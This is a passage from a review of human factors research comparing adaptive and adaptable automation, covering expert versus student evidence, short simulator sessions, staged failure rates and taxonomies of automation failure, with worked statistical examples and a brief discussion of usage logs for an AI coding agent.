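An earlier experiment in the 2018 slides did measure both. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on performance after a failure, on workload or on situation awareness. But the reported statistics imply only six participants, so the experiment is very weak evidence that the procedures do no harm after a failure. The summary table lists the participants as licensed operators, but one slide describes them as mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.

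In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues had concluded more modestly that the question remains open for complex work and needs more studies of this kind.

### How strong is the evidence for no effect?

A 2024 comment on the dispute proposed Bayesian tests for future research and for the existing studies of experts. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for no effect, because it compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 in favour of no effect means the results were ten times as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternative. In the comment, factors above 3 count as weak evidence and factors above 10 as strong.

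A simplified example shows what eight crews could contribute. Suppose their average performance is exactly the same with low and high automation, and the alternative hypothesis is a difference of d_z = 0.5. If the standard deviation is known, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

exp(n × d_z² / 2) = exp(8 × 0.25 / 2) = 2.7.

Even a perfect null result from eight crews would therefore fall short of weak evidence against a moderate effect. It would take 19 crews for the factor to pass 10. Against a very large effect (d_z = 1), the same result from eight crews would give a factor of about 55.

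The example also illustrates Jamieson and Skraaning's reservation that the results of Bayesian methods can depend on subjective assumptions. Researchers on both sides would have to agree in advance how large a loss of performance the lumberjack effect predicts. They cannot get that size from the 2014 meta-analysis, because it recorded only the order of the conditions.

### Expertise or something else?

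Given this exchange, designers cannot assume that the laboratory trade-off holds in a nuclear control room. But the evidence does not establish that expertise removes the trade-off, because the nuclear experiment also differed from the typical student experiment in its task, crew, kind of failure and measures. Any of these differences could also explain the different result.

To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give students and professionals the same task with the same automation. This is difficult because students cannot run a nuclear plant, and a task simple enough for them makes little use of what operators know. The drone-routing experiment had the second problem because its military participants were novices at the task. The Army pilots are an intermediate case because the task battery resembles cockpit work but does not use most of what a pilot has learned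 about flying.

Defenders of the lumberjack effect also point to accidents. A later commentary classified 58% of the 26 accidents and incidents in one review of aircraft automation as involving lost awareness. The crews were experienced, so expertise does not make people immune. But accident reports leave out the flights on which a crew noticed the problem and recovered, so nobody can use them to calculate whether more automation raises the chance of failure or by how much.

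Even the degree of automation may be hard to define in a real plant. For a 1998 experiment, specialists sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. The simulated plant had automatic controllers, safety protections, interlocks that block dangerous actions, and programs that start groups of components in sequence. When Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed the experiment, they tried to reproduce the sorting by measuring how often and for how long these devices acted. They could not match the specialists' judgement, and found that almost any classification was possible depending on what they measured. In the student experiments, by contrast, the designers built the levels of automation themselves and knew which was higher.

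Generalizing from students to trained operators is harder for adaptive and adaptable automation than for the lumberjack effect. The lumberjack effect has been studied in 18 pooled experiments and at least a few tests with professionals, yet researchers still disagree about whether it holds in complex work. Only a handful of small experiments compare control modes, and their results often conflict even among people with similar experience. Students' results can suggest problems to look for in a control room, such as confusion about which tasks are automated, but they are a poor basis for predicting how large those problems would be there or whether they would outweigh the benefits.

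### Adaptive automation with air traffic controllers

Some experiments have tested adaptive automation with people trained for the job, though they compare it with conditions other than adaptable control. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) tested 12 students who were finishing a three-year course in air traffic control. They were not yet professionals, but they knew the work and the interface well.

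Each participant handled two 15-minute traffic scenarios that went from easy to hard, one with adaptive aids and one without. A program estimated workload from brain signals, averaged over 30 seconds. When the estimate passed the participant's own threshold, the radar screen hid irrelevant aircraft, showed only critical alarms, highlighted the calling aircraft and made collision warnings more conspicuous. The computer filtered and emphasised information but made no decisions, so the degree of automation stayed low.

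The aids came on more often during hard traffic, as intended. Participants also responded faster with the aids, on an index that combined seven interaction times and adjusted for the number of aircraft (p = 0.045). In hard traffic, the brain-based estimate of workload was lower with the aids (p = 0.04). The difference on the NASA-TLX questionnaire was not significant (p = 0.068), although the discussion section treats it as confirming the result.

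These p-values give only modest support. Aricò and colleagues made four comparisons of the brain-based estimate, and none met the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0125. The experiment also had no condition in which the aids stayed on throughout. A less cluttered screen might speed up a controller's work whenever it appears, so the benefit may not depend on when the aids turn on. Aricò and colleagues warn that permanent aids could leave controllers with too little to do, but they did not test this.

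They also describe an earlier study in which four expert controllers worked in a simulator for 50 minutes. In the introduction, they report that the four performed better under adaptive automation, but in the discussion they say that this improvement came from questionnaires and was not statistically significant.

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), who designed the vigilance trigger for air traffic controllers, did use working professionals. The 14 participants were men from the Italian air navigation service, with an average age of 45. They supervised simulated traffic based on data from Munich airport in two 45-minute scenarios, in random order. In one scenario, automation stayed at a high level and solved most problems. In the other, the system checked the controller's vigilance every five minutes and switched to a lower level of automation if vigilance had been mostly poor.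 At the lower level, controllers had to accept each aircraft and resolve conflicts by hand, while the screen drew attention to aircraft they had neglected.

Vigilance, estimated from brain signals, fell by 49.9% between the first and last five minutes with fixed high automation and by 21.4% with adaptive automation. The system classified controllers as having low vigilance 60% of the time in the fixed condition and 39% in the adaptive one. Average workload ratings were 43 with adaptive automation and 38 with fixed, but the difference was not significant.

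The same brain-based score triggered the shifts and measured their success, so independent evidence is very important. Eye tracking provided some, since controllers looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive condition. But at the lower level of automation they had to accept each new aircraft by hand, which would make them look at it whether or not they were more alert.

The experiment had no measure of the controllers' performance, because the highly automated system left them almost nothing to do. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the controllers performed best with adaptive automation. The experiment also lacked a condition with the same changes in automation at random times, which the researchers recommend for future studies. Manual work at fixed ten-minute intervals might have kept the controllers just as alert.

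Neither experiment had an adaptable condition. In the first, an adaptable condition could have given controllers a key to clear the radar screen, and the comparison would have shown whether busy people remember to use it. In the second, controllers would have had to notice their own lapses in vigilance and ask for more work. People whose attention has drifted may be the least likely to do that, which would favour an automatic trigger, but experienced controllers might learn to take back some manual work before they become bored.

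## What do short simulator sessions leave out?

The gearbox and steering experiments each took little more than an hour, and participants spent only part of that time with any one control mode. The steering experiment by Melman and colleagues lasted about 75 minutes. Each driver practised with adaptable steering for two minutes and then drove with it for just under nine. In the adaptable group of the gearbox experiment, the robot moved for about 25 minutes in total across four gearboxes. Even the seven-hour Swiss process-control experiment was shorter than one ordinary shift.

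Over months or years of using automation at work, people get better at using it, revise how far they trust it, forget skills they no longer practise and stop using features they dislike. They also get tired and bored during each shift. An experiment too short to capture these changes can favour one control mode over another, and which mode it favours depends on the change it misses.

### Learning when to switch

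Under adaptive control, the designer has already decided when a shift is worthwhile, so a beginner can benefit from that judgement within minutes. An operator with adaptable control must develop the same judgement while still learning the task. A short session therefore probably favours adaptive control.

Suppose that deciding when to switch adds 12 points of workload at first, and that this burden halves with every five hours of practice. Unexpected shifts under adaptive control add a steady 4 points. The two burdens are equal after h hours, when

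12 × 2^(−h/5) = 4, so h = 5 × log₂ 3 ≈ 7.9.

An experiment that measured workload after one hour would find adaptive control better by about 6 points. After a 40-hour week, adaptable control would be better by almost 4. If operators also learned to predict the trigger, adaptable control would overtake adaptive control later or not at all. The direct comparisons were too short to estimate either rate of learning.

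*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* concludes that learning in the gearbox experiment happened mostly at the beginning, because the robot's cycle times levelled off after the first gearbox. But those times don't show whether participants had learned when to change the speed. They made only about one change each, so they had hardly practised that decision. People can also need time to get used to a change once it is made. Melman and colleagues mention an earlier lane-changing study in which drivers needed several trials to adjust to a new steering sensitivity.

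But more practice may not lead to more switching. In another experiment, 40 people trained for three hours on a process-control simulation with six levels of automation, then used it for two and a half hours. Most seldom changed the level. They usually chose one that took over most tasks but left them the decisions. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pooled five experiments with 154 people and found that about 95% clearly preferred one level.

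Adaptable automation can therefore become nearly static, with each person staying at a level they have chosen. This may be a sensible way to avoid the work of switching, but a person's favourite level is not necessarily the best one. *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018) found that operators did better with a level the researchers assigned than with one they chose themselves. This result doesn't favour adaptive control, because a fixed assigned level is not adaptive automation. It does suggest that some of the weakness of adaptable control comes from people's choices, which experience could either improve or turn into habits.

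### Trust after the first hour

At the start of a session, trust rests mostly on expectations. In the gearbox experiment, before working with the robot, the adaptive group trusted it most and the static group trusted it least, although the differences were not significant. The researchers attribute this pattern to how they had presented the robot. But they also report that participants rated their trust before receiving detailed information about how the robot would behave. The pattern may reflect chance differences among three small groups.

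A short session gives people few chances to see an adaptive system make a mistake. If a trigger makes one conspicuously wrong shift every five hours on average, at random times, only about 18% of participants would see at least one in a one-hour session (1 − e^(−1/5)). An operator would see about eight in a 40-hour week. Short sessions probably also favour adaptive control on trust. Over a longer period, operators might lose patience, or they might learn why the wrong shifts happen and stop minding them.

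Whether people use automation depends only partly on how much they trust it. *Understanding Is Key*, an analysis of trust in an automated system in real use, describes earlier research on a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which people were more likely to work by hand if they trusted their own abilities more than the automation. They turned to the automation when they could no longer cope, such as during faults, even though it was not very reliable. Under adaptable control, people may therefore change how much automation they use as they become more skilled. A beginner who hands over a task out of uncertainty may choose to do it by hand a month later.

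The 40 people on the process-control simulation trained with automation that worked either perfectly or only half the time. They were then tested with automation that worked either perfectly or 60% of the time, and their training had little influence on their performance or complacency. This suggests that people can adjust to a change in reliability within a few hours, but their training had lasted only three hours. Operators who have used a system without trouble for five years may find it much harder to change how they treat it.

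### Fatigue and boredom

Some effects of fatigue appear within minutes, while others take most of a shift. In *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022) reviewed experiments in which people did the same task for a long time. The table gives examples.

| Time on task | Activity | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Driving | Attention fell and reactions slowed |
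| 35 minutes | Attention test | Deliberate attention got worse, but involuntary attention did not |
| 63 minutes | Tracking a target while responding to signals | Responses became slower and less accurate |
| 2 hours | Switching between rules | Switching became slower and less accurate |
| 2.5 hours | Visual attention task | Performance improved with practice, then declined with fatigue |
| Two 8-hour shifts | Professional drivers in a train simulator | Moderate fatigue: unnecessary braking. Extreme fatigue: missed actions |

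If operators' errors change with fatigue as the train drivers' did, a moderately tired operator with adaptable control might press the switch too often, while a very tired one might not press it at all. In another experiment, tired people explored an unfamiliar computer interface less systematically, so tired operators might also overlook automation that could help them. A session that ends before people get tired therefore probably favours adaptable control.

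Hinss and colleagues similarly consider adaptive systems the better choice for responding to an operator's mental state, because adaptable systems rely on operators to judge their own state accurately. The argument is plausible, but the fatigue experiments did not compare adaptive with adaptable control. An adaptive system would also have to detect fatigue correctly, and its mistakes could be especially disruptive late in a shift.

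Research on task switching supports a different solution, which is to warn operators before a shift. In several experiments, fatigue made switching harder, but people coped better if they had a cue about what was coming. In another, fatigue did not make switching harder, and people reacted faster when they had longer to prepare. Operators have time to prepare when they order a shift themselves. Under adaptive control, a few seconds' warning could matter as much to a tired operator as who makes the decision.

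In an experiment on sleep loss, a decision aid helped protect performance after people had been awake for a long time. The sleep-deprived participants also seemed to compensate for their tiredness by watching more attentively for failures of the aid. They may have been able to do this only because they knew they were tired, and fatigue that builds up gradually during a routine shift is easier to miss.

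Boredom may have the opposite effect on the comparison. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* suggests that people doing monotonous work could welcome the extra demands of adaptable control, because they would have something to decide. In the gearbox experiment, people who found the task more demanding at first also tended to report more flow, but that correlation comes from 27 people, most of whom probably still found the robot new. If choosing the speed does make a dull job more interesting, a one-hour session would underestimate the benefit of adaptable control. But the choice could also become routine, and vigilance can fade within a single session, as it did among the Italian air traffic controllers.

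### Complacency and fading skills

Complacency is a decline in how closely people monitor automation. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, researchers have good evidence on when it occurs and how to prevent it, for example by returning control to the operator from time to time. Adaptive automation can do this without a request. With adaptable automation, the operator must choose to take back control, and a complacent operator sees little reason to do so.

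A short session may therefore favour adaptable control, especially when people choose a high degree of automation and leave it there. They benefit from the automation immediately, while the drawback appears only if something later goes wrong. However, adaptive control is not guaranteed to have an advantage, since returning control on a fixed timetable might work just as well. Operators may also become complacent about the trigger and stop monitoring their own workload, expecting the system to do it.

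In the 40-person experiment, complacency appeared during a two-and-a-half-hour test among operators whose automation was fully reliable. But a laboratory session limits how far complacency can develop. Hinss and colleagues cite a passenger ship that ran aground, at a cost of more than $7 million, after the crew had relied on its automatic navigation for about a day without noticing a problem.

Manual skills usually fade too slowly for a short session to show the loss. Participants have just learned the task and have had no time to forget it, so the results favor whichever mode automates more. In the robotic-arm experiment, operators who could choose the level of automation often selected the highest, so adaptable control would probably have reduced their manual practice over a year. If a performance trigger instead hands control to the computer whenever the operator struggles, the operator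 gets plenty of practice in easy conditions but little in difficult ones.

Skill loss may go unnoticed while the automation keeps running. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, describes deskilling that became apparent when people had to work without automation. An experiment on control modes could reveal the same problem by turning off the automation at the end and having everyone do the whole task by hand. This test would have to follow weeks or months of use, because after an hour it would mostly measure how well people had learned the task.

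Chavaillaz, Wastell and Sauer (2016) and Sauer and Chavaillaz (2017) studied a longer period by bringing people back to adaptable automation after a break of several months. These experiments are relevant to an operator returning from long leave, for example, because they measure what people retain after using neither the automation nor their manual skills. Operators who work with automation every day are in a different position because supervising it keeps some skills fresh while others fade. Both experiments tested only adaptable automation, so they can't show whether people would have retained more under adaptive control.

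*Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception* examined comfort in automated driving through two simulator studies held a year apart. The software gave every participant identical drives, which makes it easier to attribute a change in the ratings to the people and not to the traffic. The same approach would work for ratings of trust or workload under different control modes, but it would still miss what people learn by using a system between sessions.

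### Features that people stop using

Experiments usually require participants to keep their assigned control mode, while many people can switch off a feature they dislike in their own car or at their own desk. This probably biases short sessions in favour of adaptive control, because the results include its benefits even for people who would soon switch it off. Some drivers in the steering experiment already disliked the adaptive mode. Melman and colleagues expect disuse to become a concern as drivers gain experience.

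Suppose that adaptive steering reduces drift in curves by 10 centimetres and adaptable steering reduces it by 8. If 60% of owners keep the adaptive system on and 90% keep using the adaptable one, the average reductions across all owners are 6 and 7.2 centimetres. The adaptive system would then reduce drift less on the road, despite performing better in the laboratory. Adaptable steering could lose this advantage if drivers forgot about the buttons after the first month.

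Usage logs can record people's behavior for much longer than an experiment can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Users must approve each action by default but can let the agent proceed without approval, which makes it a form of adaptable automation. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. A one-hour experiment would have captured only the beginners' approach. In a later report on about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic puts average use at 20 hours a week.

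Comparing control modes in these logs cannot establish which works better, because users were not randomly assigned to them. People who grant automatic approval may have easier projects, more skill or a greater tolerance for mistakes. The rise in automatic approval with experience may also partly reflect who keeps using the product. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always use automatic approval and the other 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80 remain after 750 sessions, the share using automatic approval has risen from 20% to 43% without anyone changing their behaviour. Anthropic also notes that some of the increase may come from users adjusting the default setting to suit a preference for more independence.

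The agent also sometimes hands control back by stopping to ask a question, and on complex tasks it does this more often than users interrupt it. Comparing the results of these stops with those of users' interruptions would not fairly test adaptive against adaptable control, because the stops and interruptions happen for different reasons. The agent most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, while users most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or correct a mistake.

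### Does a simulator rank the modes correctly?

A longer experiment could still mislead if people behave differently in a simulator. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if people get the same scores as they do in the real task. It has relative validity if the scores differ but the conditions rank in the same order, ideally with similar differences between them. For example, drivers might stray 30 centimetres with adaptable steering and 25 with adaptive steering in a simulator, but only 20 and 17 on a real road. The simulator distances would be too large, but adaptive steering would be the better mode in both settings.

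Relative validity is enough to choose between modes on a single outcome, but not when each mode is better at something different, as in many of the direct comparisons. A designer who has to weigh a few centimetres of lane-keeping accuracy against a slower response to a fault needs to know how large both differences would be in real use.

Melman and colleagues say that simulators have shown relative validity in short experiments like theirs, but that drivers' long-term response to either kind of steering is unknown. They fixed the car's speed because drivers in the same simulator had previously chosen very different speeds, which strongly affect lane-keeping. This removed a source of variation but prevented drivers from slowing down for a bend. On a real road, a driver who forgot to change the steering setting could slow down to compensate, which might reduce the advantage of adaptive control.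 The overtaking section was also unusually demanding, with a lane change every 3.6 seconds when traffic was densest.

The gearbox experiment avoided the problem of simulator validity by using a real robot, which its researchers count among its strengths. However, safety rules limited the robot's speed, so participants sometimes had to wait for it even at the highest setting. The camera could also misjudge a person's position by up to about 20 centimetres, so the researchers made the adaptive robot slow down earlier than it otherwise would have. A factory with the same equipment would face similar limits, which makes the results more realistic in that respect. But an hour with a real robot reveals little about how people would work with it after a year. For questions about learning, trust or lost skills, a simple simulator that people use every week for several months could provide better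 evidence.

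## What do staged failures do to the results?

Automation in cockpits and control rooms rarely fails, so even several months of weekly sessions might not include one genuine failure. Experimenters therefore stage failures, often several per hour. This gives them something to measure, but it also teaches participants to expect failures, so they watch the automation more closely than operators who have not seen it fail for years.

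### Why experimenters stage so many failures

Suppose that a plant's automation fails once in every 1,000 hours on average. The Swiss cabin experiment tested 36 people for four hours each, a total of 144 operator-hours. If the researchers had waited for natural failures at that rate, they could have expected

144 / 1,000 = 0.14 failures

in the whole experiment. The chance of seeing at least one would have been about 13%. To see one failure per participant on average, they would have had to test each person for 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work.

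Most researchers want several failures per person, because one response is a poor guide to how someone usually responds. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) staged two pump faults in every 20-minute run of a simulated chemical plant at Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre. That is six faults an hour, or 6,000 times the rate of one per 1,000 hours assumed above. Each participant met about 32 faults in just over five hours. At the assumed rate, a full-time operator would take about 16 years to meet as many.

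Reliability percentages can obscure how unusual such conditions are. If an aid makes one decision a minute, 90% reliability means six errors an hour, and 99% means one every 100 minutes. One error in 1,000 hours would require 99.998% reliability.

### What participants learn from frequent failures

A simple model gives an idea of how much the failure rate could affect monitoring. Suppose that each check of the automation costs the operator a little effort, c, and that every hour in which a failure goes unnoticed costs L. If failures occur λ times per hour and the operator checks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 on average. The total cost per hour is then

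c/T + λLT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c / λL). The best interval between checks therefore grows with the square root of the time between failures.

If it makes sense to check every 10 seconds when there are six failures an hour, the best interval at one failure per 1,000 hours is √6,000 ≈ 77 times as long, or about 13 minutes. The average delay in noticing a failure would rise from 5 seconds to more than 6 minutes, even though the operator was checking at the best interval. If an unnoticed failure does 100 times as much harm in a real plant as in the laboratory, the best interval would shorten to about 77 seconds.

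People often miss the first failure of an automated system but detect later ones better. A single failure can also sharply reduce their trust. Some researchers have therefore suggested exposing operators to failures during training to counter complacency. In an experiment with frequent failures, every participant gets this exposure, whatever the control mode.

The eight nuclear crews at the centre of the dispute over licensed operators faced a stuck valve in all four of their scenarios, so probably only the first one surprised them. If the researchers rotated the order of the conditions evenly, only two crews faced that first fault at each level of automation.

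Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, examined how people monitor when failures are rarer. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Participants had more trust in more reliable systems but monitored them less well, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. They also monitored less well as they gained experience with the system, and when the displays were more demanding to watch.

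In the Idaho experiment, by contrast, people got better at handling faults with experience. In the minute after a fault, at least one quantity in the plant was out of range for an average of 15.1 seconds on the first day of testing and 8.1 seconds on the fourth. The results may differ because the Idaho participants met eight faults a day, while Bailey and Scerbo's had long periods in which nothing went wrong. However, the Idaho participants also got better at routine changes in production, so some of their improvement came from learning to run the plant.

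The pattern of failures also affects how well people detect them. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 people in 30-minute sessions with automation whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting failures than those whose automation varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. Experiments that use visibly erratic automation, or give participants little else to do, will therefore tend to underestimate complacency.

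### One observation per person

Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman pointed out in 1996 that experiments on monitoring usually put several failures into one session. Only a handful of experiments have since used a first-failure design, in which each participant encounters a single failure.

The design avoids teaching people to expect failures, but it yields very little data. Each person provides one yes-or-no observation, under one control mode. Suppose that 50% of operators would notice the failure under one mode and 80% under another, an average of 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the number of people needed in each group is

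n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.20)]² / (0.80 − 0.50)² ≈ 39.

A comparison of adaptive, adaptable and static automation would need 117 people, more than three times as many as the Swiss experiment had. With 12 people per group, the chance of detecting the difference is about one in three. If 6 of 12 people noticed the failure under one mode, all 12 would have to notice it under the other for the difference to be significant by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

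Small groups also cannot establish that a mode is safe. Even if all 12 people in a group notice the failure, as many as 22% of the wider population could miss it. At that rate, a group of 12 would still have about a 5% chance of containing nobody who missed it (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

Researchers can get more information from each participant by recording how long they take to notice the failure. A difference between 20 seconds and two minutes may matter a great deal even if everyone notices eventually. But some participants may never notice, and leaving them out of the average would make the worst mode look better than it is.

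A first failure in the laboratory may still surprise people less than one at work. Two hours without a fault give people less reason to trust a system than two years do, and volunteers may suspect that the researchers have planned something. The design therefore reduces the bias from frequent failures but does not remove it.

### Reliability and the choice of automation

Automation that often fails can still be useful. In an experiment on working with robots, people carried out a reconnaissance mission with an automatic target recogniser of low, medium or high reliability. Overall, the person and the recogniser together performed better than either alone. A second experiment compared working without the recogniser, static automation and adaptive automation that responded to task demands. People reported lower workload, more trust and more self-confidence with adaptive automation. Neither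 experiment could test whether this advantage depends on the recogniser's reliability, because the first varied only reliability and the second varied only the control mode.

In another experiment, 45 people used the flight task battery with automation that was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable, spending six minutes at each of five levels of automation from manual to fully automatic. Performance generally improved with both reliability and the level of automation. There was no significant interaction between the two (p = 0.905), but with about 15 people per reliability group, the experiment could have missed a substantial one. An on-screen indicator also showed participants when the automation had failed, so the experiment could not measure how well they would have monitored it themselves.

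After each run, the participants said which level of automation they would have chosen, and they tended to choose a lower one when the automation kept failing. Frequent failures in an experiment on adaptable control may therefore lead people to use less automation than they would at work. However, stated choices may exaggerate this effect. In the process-control simulation, unreliable automation reduced the 40 participants' performance and self-confidence, yet few of them switched levels often.

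Trust ratings are a poor guide to whether people will change how they use automation. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 military aviators with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators could switch it on with or without a prompt, and their reported trust did not predict how they used it. They switched it on unprompted more often for tracking and fuel management than for other tasks, and followed prompts more often when their workload was higher.

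### Four ways of running a chemical plant

The Idaho experiment produced the most detailed figures on how adaptable automation performs under repeated faults, although it had no adaptive condition. Sixteen laboratory employees, four of whom had experience as process operators, controlled seven quantities in a set of tanks that mixed a fictional chemical. Before testing, each had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown.

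Every participant worked in four modes. In the manual mode, they controlled everything. In the intermediate mode, the computer proposed actions and carried them out if the participant agreed. In the adaptable mode, participants could hand any of four sections of the plant to the computer, as long as the sections feeding it were automated too. In the automatic mode, the computer ran the whole plant, but participants could take over individual pumps and valves.

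The first two columns of figures show how many seconds per minute, on average, at least one quantity was out of range. The last two show estimated totals per hour at different fault rates, assuming each fault affects one minute and the other minutes are normal.

| Mode | Normal minute | Minute after a fault | Total per hour, 6 faults an hour | Total per hour, 1 fault in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
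| Manual | 5.9 | 5.8 | 353 | 354 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 7.0 | 139 | 108 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 11.9 | 115 | 48 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 16.7 | 111 | 12 |

More automation improved performance in normal running and worsened it in the minute after a fault. Le Blanc and colleagues had expected adaptable automation to beat the intermediate mode in both situations, but it did so only in normal running. They conclude that adaptable automation did not avoid the usual trade-off.

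The best mode overall depends on how often the experimenter makes the pumps fail. At one fault in 1,000 hours, automatic is by far the best. At six faults an hour, automatic and adaptable are almost equal. At ten an hour, automatic would be the worst, with a total of 177 seconds, compared with 160 for intermediate and 159 for adaptable.

At the lowest fault rate, one every ten hours, the automatic mode saves 36 seconds an hour compared with the adaptable mode. Whether that is worth a slower response to the fault depends on what the fault can do. It probably is in a plant that makes a harmless product, but in a nuclear plant, a few seconds' delay in an emergency could matter much more than ten hours of small deviations. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a rare fault as quickly as they did to one every ten minutes, which is unlikely.

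Some features of the experiment favoured manual control. A fault could begin only when all seven quantities were within range. They almost always were under automatic control, but under manual control this rule meant that faults began only when the participant was coping well. Under automatic control, participants also had to switch the faulty pump to manual before adjusting it. That probably took only a second or two once they had found the problem, so it explains little of the 11-second gap between the two modes.

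The report gives averages without significance tests, and participants differed widely. In the minute after a fault, the plant was out of range for an average of 2 seconds with the best participant and 35 seconds with the worst. One participant had 23 safety shutdowns after faults, about half the total for all 16 participants, so the differences in shutdowns between modes are especially uncertain.

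Le Blanc and colleagues also conclude that more automation reduced situation awareness, but the scores hardly support this. On questions about recent events, participants averaged 5.81 out of 6 in the manual mode and 5.73 in the automatic mode. On questions about which quantities were out of range, they did slightly worse in the manual mode, averaging 6.83 out of 7 compared with about 6.94 in the other modes. Nearly everyone answered almost everything correctly, which left little room for differences between modes.

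### What counts as a failure

The kind of failure also affects what an experiment can show. A pump that loses flow is a different problem from a computer that loses power or receives false readings. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson, who conducted the disputed nuclear study, argue that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. They propose a taxonomy to help experimenters stage more realistic failures, with three main categories:

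- Elementary failures are isolated faults that stop an automated function, such as a loss of power or a programming error.
- Systemic failures arise from connections between parts. For example, a faulty sensor can make a working controller do the wrong thing, as happened in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.
- Interaction breakdowns occur when the design does not suit the people using it, for instance because the automation has hidden modes or gives misleading advice.

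A separate group covers human and organisational problems, such as inadequate training or switching off the automation by accident.

Skraaning and Jamieson suspected that experimenters relied almost entirely on elementary failures. A review of 164 studies of automated driving found that the range of staged failures was narrow, but not quite in the way they had thought. Of the 93 failures that the reviewers could place in the taxonomy, 82 were interaction breakdowns in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two studies used systemic failures.

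Critics object that the categories overlap. If a programming error makes a decision aid give bad advice, the failure could count as an elementary failure or an interaction breakdown. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that they classify failures by mechanism, so an elementary failure involves the loss of a function, while a breakdown reflects poor design for the user. This distinction helps in clear cases, but an experimenter may still have trouble classifying an aid that is wrong 20% of the time.

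A more serious objection is that nobody has shown that people respond differently to each category of failure. If operators take equally long to notice a dead controller and one with a bad sensor, experimenters gain little by staging both. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that this evidence is missing and are running simulator experiments on systemic failures to look for it.

Other critics question the purpose of the taxonomy. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argues that the main task of human factors is to specify how displays show what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed but still causes an accident. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Chiou finds the concept of automation failure limited as the boundaries of the system expand, and favours several definitions. Chiou also worries that the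 wording could lead people to blame operators. In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), van Paassen, Landman and colleagues offer a complementary classification and point out that operators see any loss of support or wrong behaviour as a failure, whatever its technical cause.

These disagreements do not answer the practical complaint that the failures experimenters usually stage are unrepresentative of real work. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, none of the fifteen commentaries on the taxonomy defended those failures as representative.

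### Which way the bias runs

Results about routine work depend least on the failure rate. For example, the better lane-keeping with adaptive steering and the students' fewer mistaken key presses under adaptable control come from periods when the automation was working. Findings about detecting failures, recovering from them and trusting the system depend much more on the failure rate.

Frequent staged failures probably bias comparisons of failure detection against adaptive control. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better when the system shifted a task adaptively between them and the computer. The benefit appeared whether a model or the person's performance determined the shifts. Frequent failures keep operators under both kinds of control alert, so adaptive shifts improve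 detection less. The shifts would matter more if failures were rare, because complacent operators with adaptable control may not take tasks back themselves.

In the Idaho experiment, people handled faults better when they were already doing more of the work by hand. Staging many faults and averaging over the whole session therefore biases the results against whichever mode automates more. Montgomery's students used less automation when they controlled it themselves, so frequent faults would have favoured adaptable control in that task. Operators of the simulated robotic arm often chose the highest level of automation, so frequent faults would have counted against adaptable control there. In both cases, people might have chosen differently if they had expected the automation to fail often.

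Trust may also suffer more under adaptive control when failures are common. Someone with adaptable control can switch the automation off after a failure, but an adaptive system may soon turn it back on. Ratings from an experiment with frequent failures would understate how acceptable an adaptive system could be if its automation rarely failed.

The choice of failure could also bias results in favour of adaptive control. A simple pump fault leaves an adaptive system's trigger intact, but a faulty sensor could mislead both the automation and its trigger. The system might then keep control when the operator needed to take over. An operator with adaptable control could take over after noticing that two gauges disagreed. Experiments that stage only simple faults therefore miss a weakness of adaptive control. None of the direct comparisons varied how often or in what way the automation failed,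 so the size of these biases is unknown. The case for a net bias against adaptive control is strongest for the detection of rare, simple faults.

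## Why has no meta-analysis settled the question?

Researchers often use meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes into one estimate, when individual experiments are too small to decide a question. No meta-analysis comparing adaptive with adaptable automation had been found by December 2026. Human factors researchers have used the method on related questions, including the degree of automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled studies of partly automated driving, another topic with mixed findings.

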